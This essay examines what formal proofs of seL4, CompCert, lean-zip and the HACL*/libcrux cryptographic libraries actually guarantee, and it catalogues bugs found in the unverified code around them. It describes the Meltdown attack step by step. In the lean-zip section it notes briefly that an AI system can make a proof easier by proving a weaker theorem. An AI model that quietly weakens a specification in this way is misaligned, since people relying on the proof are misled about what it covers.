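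The project publishes which code its proofs cover, so reviewers could go straight to the unverified code. The audit therefore provides little new evidence about the verified code.

### Timing channels, Meltdown and Spectre

An attacker can get around the confidentiality theorem without finding any bug in the kernel. Suppose two programs, X and Y, take turns on one processor and are not allowed to communicate. Y holds a secret bit. X fills the cache with its own data and waits. If the bit is 1, Y reads a lot of memory, which pushes X's data out of the cache. If the bit is 0, Y does nothing. When X runs again, it times how long it takes to read its data, and a slow read means the bit is 1.

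The theorem holds throughout. X's memory and registers have the same contents whichever value the bit has, so the two runs satisfy s ≈ t at every step. The runs differ in the state of the cache, and thus in how long X's reads take, but the model's states include neither caches nor a clock. Constant-time programming would prevent Y from accidentally leaking a key this way, but it would not stop a malicious Y from deliberately sending data to X.

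Meltdown, which became public together with Spectre, lets a program read the kernel's memory on many Intel processors. It works as follows:

1. The program prepares an array with 256 widely spaced entries, one for each possible value of a byte, and makes sure that none of them is in the cache.
2. It tries to read a byte of kernel memory, which it has no permission to do.
3. The processor will refuse, but it takes a moment to do so. Meanwhile it already uses the forbidden byte to carry out the program's next instruction, which reads the array entry with that number.
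4. The processor notices the violation and undoes both reads. The entry stays in the cache.
5. The program measures how long each of the 256 entries takes to read. If entry 83 is fast, the byte was 83.

In a model like seL4's, a forbidden read produces only an error, and the real processor does restore every register and memory cell, as it does in the model. A proof of confidentiality in that model could be correct even though a program could still read the kernel's memory byte by byte. Spectre similarly exploits the processor's wrong guesses about what a program will do next.

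seL4 has had countermeasures against both attacks on x86 since version 9.0.0, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases*. The usual one against Meltdown is to leave almost all of the kernel out of a program's address space while the program runs, so that there is little to read. Kernel developers adopted such measures because they had heard of the attacks. The functional correctness proof had given them no reason to, since a kernel without countermeasures refines its specification just as well.

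How much this matters depends on what people use seL4 for. Neutrality, a company that joined the Foundation in 2026, is building a cloud platform on seL4 that runs sensitive workloads side by side on ordinary hardware. In its announcement, the Foundation promises a mathematical proof of isolation between customers' workloads. In a cloud, an attacker may be able to rent a virtual machine on the same hardware as the victim's and take measurements for weeks, so customers have reason to ask whether isolation includes timing. The announcement of the 64-bit Arm proofs is more carefully worded and links its claim to the list of assumptions.

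### Time protection

In 2019 Ge, Yarom, Chothia and Heiser proposed that kernels should provide time protection, as they already provide memory protection. They implemented it in an experimental version of seL4.

The kernel clears the small caches inside the processor core whenever it switches from one security domain to another, so that X finds the same empty cache whatever Y has done. Clearing the large caches would take too long, so the kernel divides them between domains instead, a technique called cache colouring. The address of a block of memory determines which part of a large cache it can occupy. The kernel gives each domain only addresses that belong to its own part, so Y cannot push out X's data. The kernel's own code and data also leave traces in the cache, so each domain gets its own copy of most of the kernel.

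One leak remains, because clearing a cache takes longer when it holds more modified data. If Y has modified a lot, X's turn starts slightly later. The kernel therefore waits after each switch until a fixed time has passed, long enough for the worst case.

These mechanisms work only if the processor lets the kernel clear all the processor state that programs can influence, including in the components that guess a program's next steps. Heiser's group found that common Intel and Arm processors did not fully allow this. Researchers could add the missing instruction to clear this state to an open-source RISC-V processor, but buyers of commercial chips have to wait for the manufacturers to add it.

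A proof of time protection only has to show that the time X needs depends solely on information X is allowed to access. It does not have to predict how long anything takes, which would be hopeless on a modern processor. In 2023 Sison and colleagues formalised this in Isabelle for an abstract model of an operating system, which extends the ≈ relation to caches and clocks, at least in outline. Their result does not yet cover seL4's C code, and the Foundation still lists timing channels as excluded from the confidentiality proof.

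### The helicopter trial

The best-known practical test of seL4 was part of HACMS, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA to protect vehicles against hackers. The vehicles included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a paper by seL4's developers, describes the trial. In 2013 DARPA's red team, a group of professional hackers, broke into the original helicopter and gained enough control that they could have crashed it or flown it anywhere.

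Engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4. They moved the existing Linux software into virtual machines, separated critical functions from less critical ones and let them communicate only where necessary. In 2015 DARPA gave the red team six weeks and access to one part of the new system, but the team could not get from there to the flight controls. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked it. Both attacks compromised some subsystems, but neither affected the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

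This is stronger evidence than a proof alone could provide, because the attackers were not limited to what the model covered. They could have exploited any bug they found in the assembly code or an unverified driver. The trial also compared the same aircraft before and after the engineers' changes. But the engineers changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the proofs. A carefully divided system on an unverified microkernel might also have resisted the same attacks for six weeks. And because the attackers wanted to take control of a helicopter, timing channels, which only reveal information, would have been of limited use to them.

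Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is sceptical of quantum key distribution but has come to view seL4 favourably. It has studied the kernel since 2016, invested in the surrounding software and worked on products based on it, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). Its staff evidently examined the assumptions too, since the Centre reported two potential problems in the TLB code, according to the notes for release 13.0.0. One was that seL4 used the same instructions on two Arm processors, although the manufacturer had documented them for only one. Neither problem caused an error at the time, but the developers changed the code anyway.

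At the same summit, Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, argued in a keynote that a system may still be unpredictable as a whole even when each component behaves exactly as its developers have proved. Better proofs about the kernel cannot remove this limit. In the helicopter, seL4 confined the damage to the camera software and the other compromised subsystems. But the attackers still controlled the camera software, so a mission that depended on its pictures could have failed even if every theorem about the kernel held.

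## CompCert and lean-zip: bugs in the unverified parts around verified code

On 64-bit Arm processors, seL4's users still have to trust the compiler. A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed the best-known one, CompCert, which handles most of C. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants that uses CompCert.

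### What a verified compiler proves

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, state CompCert's theorem roughly like this:

*If CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, then the resulting assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the program.*

Observable behaviour means the program's interactions with the outside world, such as the text it prints. "Undefined behaviour" is the C standard's term for operations after which anything may happen, such as writing past the end of an array. The theorem therefore does not protect a program from its own bugs, and a buffer overflow in the C code may remain in the compiled program.

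C also leaves some choices to the compiler. In the expression f() + g(), for instance, the compiler may call either function first. If f prints "A" and g prints "B", the source program allows both "AB" and "BA", and the compiled program must print one of them. If B(S) is the set of behaviours the source program allows and B(C) the set of behaviours the compiled program can show, the theorem is that

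B(C) ⊆ B(S).

This is refinement, as in the seL4 proofs, except that the specification is the program the user is compiling. CompCert translates the program in many small passes. Each pass has its own proof, and these combine into a proof for the whole series. The proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq, rechecks the proofs whenever someone builds CompCert from source.

These passes rely on unverified helpers for some of their work. For example, CompCert uses an unverified program to choose which variables to keep in the processor's registers. The program's choice is not guaranteed to be correct, but verified code can check it before using it.

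### From source text to executable

The theorem starts from a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program, and ends with a list of assembly instructions in the computer's memory. Users start with a text file and want an executable. According to Monniaux and Boulmé's inventory, the full chain looks like this:

| Stage | What it does | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Inserts other files and expands abbreviations | No |
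| Splitting into words | Also tells names of types from other names | No |
| Parsing | Builds a syntax tree | Largely, against a formal grammar |
| Elaboration | Simplifies the tree and adds types | No |
| Type checking | Checks that the types fit together | Largely |
| Optimisation and code generation | Turns the tree into abstract assembly instructions | Yes |
| Expansion | Replaces shorthand instructions with real ones | No |
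| Printing | Writes the instructions out as text | No |
| Assembling and linking | Produces machine code and joins it to libraries | No |

Another toolchain, such as gcc, assembles and links CompCert's output. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, also offers a tool that, for some processors, compares the finished machine code with that output.

### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the others, that compiler probably had a bug.

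This works only if each program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and correct compilers may produce different results for a program that contains any of them. Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code exist to avoid generating such programs. For example, Csmith puts arithmetic that might overflow inside functions that check for overflow.

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others incorrectly. They reported 79 bugs in gcc and 202 in LLVM, the two major open-source compilers. At least 49 of the gcc bugs and at least 75 of the LLVM bugs were in the middle end, the part that optimises the program.

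One LLVM bug shows how such mistakes arise. A compiler can shorten the test "x = a or x < b" to "x < b" if a and b are constants and a is less than b, because x = a then already implies x < b. LLVM compared a and b as unsigned numbers. In 32 bits, −3 is stored as the same bits as the unsigned number 4,294,967,293, so LLVM treated 0 as less than −3. It then shortened "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3", which gives the wrong answer when x is 0. An attempt to prove this optimisation correct would have failed, because it would have required showing that 0 < −3.

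CompCert had bugs too. The first silent error Yang and colleagues found in it concerned a function that returns the value of

−1 <= (1 && x).

The part in brackets is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 produced code that returned 0, as if the comparison were unsigned and −1 were 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, which prepares the program for the proved passes. The front end had changed the program's meaning, and the proved passes then correctly compiled the changed program.

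Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no incorrect translations, despite about six years of processor time. This result is especially convincing because they had tuned Csmith to find middle-end bugs, and it had found them in all the other compilers. However, it does not cover all of C, because Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, among other things.

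The location of the bugs is stronger evidence than their number. Monniaux and Boulmé write that CompCert has many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than usual compilers. Csmith's figures alone do not show such a large difference, since it found six silent errors in CompCert, 29 wrong-code bugs in gcc and 66 in LLVM. These counts are also not directly comparable, because the compilers differ in size and features, and gcc and LLVM received most of the testing.

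### An offset that did not fit

Two other CompCert bugs came from the model of assembly language for PowerPC processors. When a function starts, it usually reserves memory for its variables on the stack by lowering the stack pointer, which PowerPC programs keep in register r1. For a function with a lot of data, CompCert produced the instruction

stwu r1, −44432(r1).

This instruction saves the old value of r1 at an address 44,432 bytes lower and then makes r1 point to that address. But it has only 16 bits for the offset, so the offset must be between −32,768 and 32,767. In CompCert's model, the offset could be any size, so the instruction did what the proof required even though no PowerPC processor has such an instruction.

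The assembler rejected the instruction, so the user got an error message instead of a faulty program. CompCert's developers had left the limit out of the model because they expected the assembler to catch values that were too large. Correctness therefore depended on a check in someone else's unverified program. If an assembler had kept only the lowest 16 bits, −44,432 would have become 65,536 − 44,432 = 21,104. The stack pointer would have moved up instead of down, into memory that other functions were using.

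The seL4 crash during cache maintenance had a similar cause, in that the model of an instruction left out one of the processor's requirements. Limits on offsets seem easy to forget, since Monniaux and Boulmé report similar problems in CakeML, another verified compiler, and later in CompCert itself on 64-bit Arm. They warn that the assembler might not always reject a value of the wrong size.

### What remains trusted in CompCert

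Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the parts of CompCert that could make it produce incorrect code and the bugs its developers had fixed. They conclude, "None of the problems found were in the verified parts of CompCert." Two of the problems were in elaboration. In one, a program defined a three-byte array t and then, inside a function, a four-byte array also named t. When the program took the size of t on the same line as the second definition, CompCert used the first t and computed 3 instead of 4.

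Most of the bugs were in expansion and printing, the last steps that CompCert performs itself. For example, CompCert printed the operands in the wrong order for some instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third. The printed instructions were valid, so the assembler accepted them, but they were not the instructions the proof covered. Nobody had noticed because CompCert uses these instructions only when a programmer explicitly asks for them.

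A bug in CompCert's memory copying affected four types of processor. CompCert represents "copy this block" as a single shorthand instruction, which an unverified program expands into reads and writes. These need spare registers to hold data temporarily. If one of those registers also contains the address to copy to, loading data into it overwrites the address. The program must check which registers are in use, and one of its checks was wrong. The incorrect code compiled, assembled and linked without any warning.

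Several errors in the specification had no effect at the time, but could have made a later proof misleading. CompCert's model lists the registers that each shorthand instruction overwrites. Some of the lists for Arm and RISC-V processors were incomplete, but CompCert never stored anything important in the registers they left out. To make code faster, some compilers don't save the return address in functions that call no others. If somebody had added this optimisation to CompCert for 64-bit Arm or RISC-V, every proof would have succeeded, but some compiled functions would have lost their return address.

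*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides the trusted computing base into formal models, components without a model, and the tools that check the proof. CompCert's bugs came from the first two. Monniaux and Boulmé know of none caused by the proof assistant or by the tool that converts CompCert from Rocq's language into an executable one. They say academics often try hard to remove the need to trust such tools, although more ordinary work, such as testing every instruction that CompCert can print, would probably improve reliability more.

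The expansion step is difficult to verify because of how CompCert models memory. Each variable has its own block, and an address consists of a block and a position within it. This suits C, in which a program may not use a pointer to one variable to reach another. But a real stack is one continuous stretch of memory, and reserving space on it means subtracting from a numerical address, which the model cannot easily express. Other researchers have extended the proof to continuous memory for x86 processors, but CompCert's developers had not adopted their work by 2022.

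CompCert also assumes that a request for more memory always succeeds. Real requests can fail, so careful programs check for this. In theory, a verified optimisation could remove such a check as unnecessary, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

Proofs about separate components do not automatically combine into a proof about the whole system. Heiser, as quoted by Monniaux and Boulmé, argues that compiling the seL4 kernel with CompCert would not give a complete chain of proofs. CompCert and seL4 use different logics, and nobody can be certain that their proofs rest on the same assumptions about the meaning of C. The seL4 project instead relies on its binary correctness proofs, which cover the machine code that gcc produces.

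TELEPERM XS's developers use CompCert with these limits in mind. They strictly avoid language extensions that the proof does not cover, and they describe the trusted computing base as the limit of CompCert's guarantee. Avoiding extensions is easier for safety software than for most programs, because another tool generates the C code and can use only the supported part of the language.

### A compression library written and proved by an AI system

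Experts built CompCert over many years. In 2026 an AI system produced a verified program with little human help. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay on the website of Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project, describes the experiment. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Anthropic's Claude translate zlib, a widely used C compression library, into Lean. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so the program and its proofs could be written in the same language. The translation, called lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it.

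The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (1,073,741,824 bytes), at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. Lean's proof checker accepted the proof, though the checker itself has had a flaw, discussed in a later section.

The size limit comes from a requirement of Lean, not from compression. Every function in a Lean proof must eventually stop, and a common way to ensure this is to give the function "fuel", a counter that goes down with each step and stops the function at zero. Claude chose enough fuel for any data below one gibibyte. The essay calls the limit an artifact that a human engineer would probably have avoided. In a later version of the theorem, which Lean presents on its website, the caller sets a maximum output size and the guarantee holds for all data up to that size. The original limit was harmless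 and clearly stated, but it shows that an AI system can also make a proof easier by proving a slightly weaker theorem, so somebody still has to check what the theorem states.

The round-trip theorem also does not cover how lean-zip handles files that it did not compress itself. The theorem would hold even for a useless program that only added a marker to the front of the data, removed it again to decompress, and crashed on any file without one. An attacker can send a file that no compressor would produce. The tests that lean-zip passed and the other theorems about it provide some assurance about files from other sources.

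### Fuzzing lean-zip

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs. Claude did most of the work here too. The tester first removed all theorems and documentation from lean-zip, because signs that the code was verified might have led Claude to give up early.

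Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including decompression and the unpacking of ZIP archives. Claude also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib, and ran the program with tools that detect invalid memory accesses. In 105,823,818 runs, it found four inputs that caused crashes. These exposed two bugs, neither of which was a memory error in lean-zip's own code.

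The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C and C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, because each array starts with a 24-byte header. On a 64-bit computer, numbers go up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again from zero. If a program asks to read 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from a file, the runtime therefore calculates

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 23 (mod 2⁶⁴).

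It reserves 23 bytes, too few even for the array's header, and then copies the file's contents to where the array should be. This is a heap buffer overflow, a type of bug that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger it, because an archive has a field for the size of its contents, and in this one the field was set to the largest possible value.

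The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which requests this claimed size of data from the runtime without checking the file's actual length. A tiny file with a claimed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) makes the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use this for denial of service, for example to shut down a website that unpacks uploaded files. The ordinary unzip program handles such files without trouble.

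Both malicious archives worked only because the parser did not compare the claimed size with the length of the file. Even with that check, the flaw in the runtime would still have threatened other Lean programs. Nothing had been proved about the parser, but the post first describes the tested program as "purely the verified code", so even someone who had carefully prepared the code for a test could lose track of which parts had been verified.

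A proof about the parser might not have exposed either bug. A proof that it unpacks valid archives correctly would not have required a check for false sizes. A better specification could require the parser never to request more data than the file contains, but somebody would have to think of including that requirement. Bugs in the runtime are even harder to expose with a proof, because every proof about how a Lean program runs assumes that the runtime works.

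Lean 4.29.1, released on 14 April, fixed the overflow (Lean, 2026). The runtime now checks its arithmetic and reports an out-of-memory error when a request is too large.

### What the two tests measured

The blog post compares its findings with those of Yang and colleagues, who also found no bugs in the verified code and several in the code next to it. But Csmith tested the property that CompCert's theorem covers. It compared what the compiled programs printed, so a faulty optimisation would have shown up as a wrong checksum. The fuzzers and memory tools used on lean-zip mainly looked for crashes and invalid memory accesses, which the round-trip theorem does not cover. They might well have missed it if lean-zip had decompressed a file to the wrong text.

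Lean's memory safety probably explains much of the clean result. Ordinary Lean code cannot write past the end of an array, whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about it. Claude attributed the absence of such bugs to Lean's type system. This is a real advantage over C. The original zlib's website, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists a recently fixed bug that could write up to eight megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. But translating zlib into another memory-safe language, without any proofs, would probably have prevented that bug too.

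The unverified code in both projects is also hard to specify completely and accurately, because it reads text and files from outside or deals with the processor and the computer's memory. Extending the proofs may therefore help less than the clean record of the existing ones suggests, since the new proofs would need models of messier things, and such models can be wrong, as the PowerPC model was. The front end of CompCert gives some reason for optimism, however. Partly because of Csmith's results, CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to cover C's implicit conversions between numeric types, which had caused problems in 2011. The two elaboration bugs in the 2022 inventory were rare corner cases.

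The runtime bug also shows a danger of sharing a trusted base. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, so any Lean program that let an attacker choose the size of a read was at risk, however good its proofs were. Because the base is shared, a single update can fix all of these programs, but only if their maintainers rebuild them with the new version.

Fuzzing can find such bugs with little money or time. Yang and colleagues estimate that each bug they found cost less than $1,000, including salaries, and the lean-zip test took one weekend. They also point out that nobody at the time understood well which tests a proof makes unnecessary. The developers of CompCert-KVX, an extended version of CompCert, still run random tests alongside their proofs. In one such test, they found that the compiler was printing "nand" as "and", which leaves out the final step of flipping every bit of the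 result.

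## HACL* and libcrux: bugs in verified cryptographic libraries

A cryptographic library provides encryption, signature and hashing routines for other programs to call. The developers of HACL* and libcrux have proved large parts of these two libraries correct. One theorem and a short table show what CompCert's proof covers. But a cryptographic library contains dozens of algorithms, often in several versions for different processors, and only some of them have proofs. This makes it hard to tell users what "formally verified" means, and in 2026 it led to a public quarrel.

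Researchers at Inria (a French research institute), Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University developed HACL*. Firefox, the Linux kernel and the Tezos blockchain use it, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. libcrux comes from Cryspen, a company Bhargavan founded in 2021 with Franziskus Kiefer and Jonathan Protzenko. The messaging app Signal uses libcrux's implementation of ML-KEM and has roughly 40 million daily users, according to *Roughly one in twelve* by the blogger bshastry. OpenSSH also contains C code generated from libcrux.

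### From proof to running program

HACL*'s developers write each algorithm in F*, a programming language and proof assistant. They prove that the code is memory-safe and computes the same function as a mathematical specification. A tool called KaRaMeL then translates the F* code into C, and an ordinary compiler turns the C into machine code.

libcrux takes many of its algorithms from HACL*, translates them into the programming language Rust and adds unverified Rust functions for calling them. For ML-KEM, the standardised form of Kyber, and ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard for signatures, Cryspen's programmers write the Rust code themselves. Another tool, hax, translates this code into F*, and they prove theorems about the translation. The compiler still works from the original Rust.

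A mistake in KaRaMeL could therefore turn correctly proved code into a faulty program. Mistakes in hax cannot damage the program, but they may mean that the proof is about a different program from the one that runs.

Amazon's s2n-bignum library needs neither translator, because its proofs are about assembly code. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library written entirely by language models, takes the same approach for six types of processor. Its developers need a Lean description of what each processor instruction does, and such a description can be wrong, as CompCert's impossible PowerPC offset shows.

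### Nine years of HACL*

In his February 2026 essay on the limits of verification, Bhargavan reports that HACL* has 245,000 lines of verified F* code, which produce about 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines are unverified C stubs that come with KaRaMeL and handle matters such as byte order. The stubs make up just over 1% of the finished code, but since 2017 users have found bugs in them more often than the developers have found errors in the specifications.

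Byte order causes bugs because it differs between processors. A big-endian processor stores the number 258, which is 1 × 256 + 2, as the bytes 1, 2, and a little-endian one stores it as 2, 1. A program that assumes the wrong order reads it as 513. Nearly all phones and personal computers are little-endian, so developers who test only on those can miss the mistake. HACL*'s users found such bugs on platforms that the project's automatic tests did not support. OpenSSH had a similar problem with its C code from libcrux. An October 2024 patch, which openSUSE distributes, fixes the post-quantum key exchange on big-endian machines.

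Bhargavan also reports two errors in the specifications. After finding them, the developers had to change the code as well as the proofs, so the verified code presumably contained the same errors. He writes in the same essay that large verified components have remained free of bugs. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless errors inherited from a specification do not count as bugs.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities

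*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two Cryspen libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified code and four are in specifications or proofs. The paper is a preprint, but Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, has published many of the details, including the faulty lines of code.

The clearest example in unverified code is a bug that Filippo Valsorda reported in November 2025. He gave libcrux's version of ML-DSA the same starting value on two Arm computers and got different keys and signatures. ML-DSA relies on the hash function SHA-3, which repeatedly combines two numbers by "exclusive or" and rotates the bits of the result. Some Arm processors have a single instruction for this. For the others, libcrux had a fallback routine that was meant to do the same with ordinary instructions but passed the wrong arguments, so SHA-3 returned wrong values.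 According to the advisory in GitLab's database, this caused ML-KEM to produce wrong shared secrets and ML-DSA to produce invalid signatures.

The proofs assumed that the operation worked. Bhargavan, who wrote the fallback, explains that his own Arm machines never ran it because they had the special instruction. Standard test values would have exposed the bug on any machine without the instruction.

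Kobeissi's list also includes a bug in Signal's post-quantum ratchet, the part of the protocol that keeps replacing the keys during a conversation. Different versions of the code handled byte order differently, which caused real decryption failures. Cryspen had contributed to a formal analysis of this protocol, but such analyses normally treat messages as abstract objects with no byte order.

The two sides disagree most about a bug in hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to a public key. The library numbers messages with a 32-bit counter and uses the number to make the nonce. After 2³² (about 4.3 billion) messages, the counter restarts from zero and the nonces repeat, which is as damaging here as in the attack on Wi-Fi. The code checked for this, but it compared the counter with 2⁹⁶ − 1, which a 32-bit number cannot reach. Symbolic Software calls the bug critical. Cryspen rated it medium,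 which seems reasonable because an application sending a thousand messages a second under one key would need about 50 days to trigger it.

Some of the other mistakes are cruder. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes a verified decryption routine that correctly returned an error for a damaged message, and an unverified wrapper that then crashed the program. The correct line was directly below the faulty one, but someone had commented it out.

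Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reports a bug in the code that connects libcrux to a TLS library. A common type of signature consists of two 32-byte numbers. The standard encoding puts an extra zero byte in front of any number whose first bit is 1, to mark it as positive. The code accepted only numbers encoded in exactly 32 bytes. Each number passed half the time, so the code rejected three out of four valid signatures, which almost any test with real signatures would have revealed.

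The same post examines Bertie, a TLS program that researchers have used for verification work. Bertie does not check who issued a certificate or whether it belongs to the right website, so attackers can impersonate any server with a certificate they made themselves. Proofs about the handshake did not reveal that these checks were missing.

### A wrong constant in the specification

ML-KEM works with numbers from 0 to 3328. To save space, the sender rounds many of them to d bits, and the receiver scales them up again. If d = 4, the sender transmits a number y from 0 to 15, and the receiver replaces it with the whole number closest to 3329·y/16.

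Computers usually drop the remainder when they divide whole numbers. To round a/N to the nearest whole number instead, one adds half of N before dividing. Scaling down divides by 3329, so the right number to add is 1664. Scaling up divides by 2ᵈ, so the right number is 2ᵈ⁻¹. The F* specification added 1664 in both places. It therefore defined the second step as

⌊(3329·y + 1664) / 2ᵈ⌋ instead of ⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋,

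where ⌊ ⌋ means that the remainder is dropped.

| d | y | Result in the standard | Result in the faulty specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 104 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The two formulas disagree on every input for four of the five values of d that ML-KEM uses (1, 4, 5 and 10), but for d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), which describes the error, incorrectly claims that they disagree on every input for all five. Even so, the specification was badly wrong, and had been since its first version in August 2024.

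The Rust code used the correct constant, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. F* never checked this proof because Cryspen's build files listed the module among those whose proofs it should accept without checking.

Symbolic Software found two more errors of this kind in ML-KEM. To multiply polynomials quickly, ML-KEM converts them into a different form, and it must convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification of encryption left out one of these conversions, although the Rust code performed it. The other error was in a lemma about a function that unpacks 12-bit numbers. The lemma stated that every result fits into a single bit, apparently because somebody had copied it from the function for 1-bit numbers and forgotten to change the 1 to 12. F* would have rejected the lemma, but the file was on a list of slow modules, which the build also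 skipped by default.

The fourth specification error concerns multiplication in ML-DSA. Kobeissi writes that the error makes some proofs for Intel processors unsound, because they assume the incorrect specification as an axiom.

### Was this a bug in verified code?

On 12 February 2026, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software presented the three ML-KEM errors as a refutation.

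The Rust code was correct in all three places, so none of these errors could have given a user a wrong key. In an independent test, bshastry compared libcrux's ML-KEM with other libraries in about 10 million runs and found no disagreement, although such a comparison cannot reveal a mistake that all the libraries share.

But nobody had checked the proofs that should have connected this code to its specification. By Symbolic Software's own evidence, the code was not verified, so "bugs in verified code" is a misleading description of what it found. More seriously, Cryspen's documentation listed these modules as fully verified, although a comment at the top of one file gave a lower status and the build skipped that file's proofs. Bhargavan wrote that all the code must be reverified before the developers accept any change to the repository. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no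 automatic test that switched on the slow modules. If that is right, Bhargavan's statement was wrong about those modules.

A specification error does the most harm once the proof is complete, because the code must then contain the same error. This presumably happened twice in HACL*. If the code is correct and only the specification is wrong, the proof cannot succeed, and whoever tries to finish it will probably discover why. Checking the proofs would therefore have protected libcrux even against its own faulty specifications. The false lemma was dangerous because it could have helped justify a later, faulty version of the function.

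I count a specification error as a bug in verified code if the code reproduces it, because users then run an incorrect program that has a valid proof.

 

### What Cryspen claimed

Cryspen's public claims varied in strength. Its web page *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography* described its post-quantum implementations as "verified to be panic free, functionally correct, and secret independent", without any exceptions. Bhargavan wrote in his essay that not all of libcrux was verified yet, and that Cryspen had begun to revise its documentation that week to reflect such details. In the introduction to *libcrux*, Cryspen warns that the library is a pre-release and asks people to contact the maintainers before using it in production.

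Symbolic Software exaggerates too. In its first post, it interprets the phrase "the highest level of assurance" to mean that libcrux is free of bugs, and later quotes "free of bugs" as Cryspen's claim.

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types and finds the same types in the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. In his view, the projects differ in how they manage these failures: how systematically they document the boundary between verified and unverified code, whether they run the proofs automatically, and how clearly they tell users what the proofs cover. Amazon takes its ML-KEM code from mlkem-native, whose developers publish a list of possible gaps in their specification, model and proof.

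### Fixes, credit and commercial interests

Both sides had commercial interests. Cryspen offered verified software and consulting on post-quantum cryptography. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and it later released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs, along with benchmarks in which hpke-ng won 43 of 62 comparisons.

Symbolic Software says it submitted four fixes, and that Cryspen closed them all, called the disclosures irresponsible, blocked its account and then copied the fixes without credit. Cryspen's security advisory of 12 February, which GCVE reproduces, does name Kobeissi as the first to report two of the problems. In his essay, Bhargavan does not mention the quarrel directly, but asks reviewers to be patient and work constructively with Cryspen. He also does not mention hpke-rs or its repeating nonces.

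Cryspen had fixed the SHA-3 fallback in version 0.0.4 of the affected packages, and it fixed the problems in the February advisory by version 0.0.7, according to GitLab.

In June 2026 Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a new company, CE Labs, under Kiefer (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026). Bhargavan stayed at Cryspen to lead the work on verification tools. Later versions of Kobeissi's paper and posts therefore refer to CE Labs, although the dispute began with Cryspen. Cryspen has since renamed itself pereq.

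### Gaps in the translation

*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, April 2026) presents five small programs that compile, pass functional tests and go through hax without a warning, although the resulting proofs miss something important for security. Kobeissi wrote the programs as demonstrations and did not find them in libcrux.

One of them exploits a command that lets a programmer assume a fact without proof. The program sets one bit of a secret key to 1, and the next line assumes that the bit is 0. Anything follows from a contradiction, so F* accepts every later claim in that function. This is dangerous, but a reviewer can search the code for such assumptions, much as the seL4 developers tracked every "sorry".

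Another program involves integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its type. Rust programs normally stop with an error on overflow in debug builds but wrap around silently in release builds. hax models only the first behaviour. The proof is still valid if every caller meets the routine's preconditions, but an unverified caller that breaks them can get a wrong result instead of the crash in the model.

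Two of the programs contain loops that repeat until a condition holds. An ML-DSA signer, for example, must discard any candidate signature that would reveal something about the secret key, and try again. If the programmer does not explain why such a loop ends, hax gives it a fuel value that is always zero. Fuel must decrease with each step, so F* would have to show that 0 is less than 0, and it can prove nothing useful about the loop. F* did not fully accept either program, but Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* attributes this to an unrelated limitation. The risk is that developers will respond by telling F* to skip the file, as Cryspen did with other modules.

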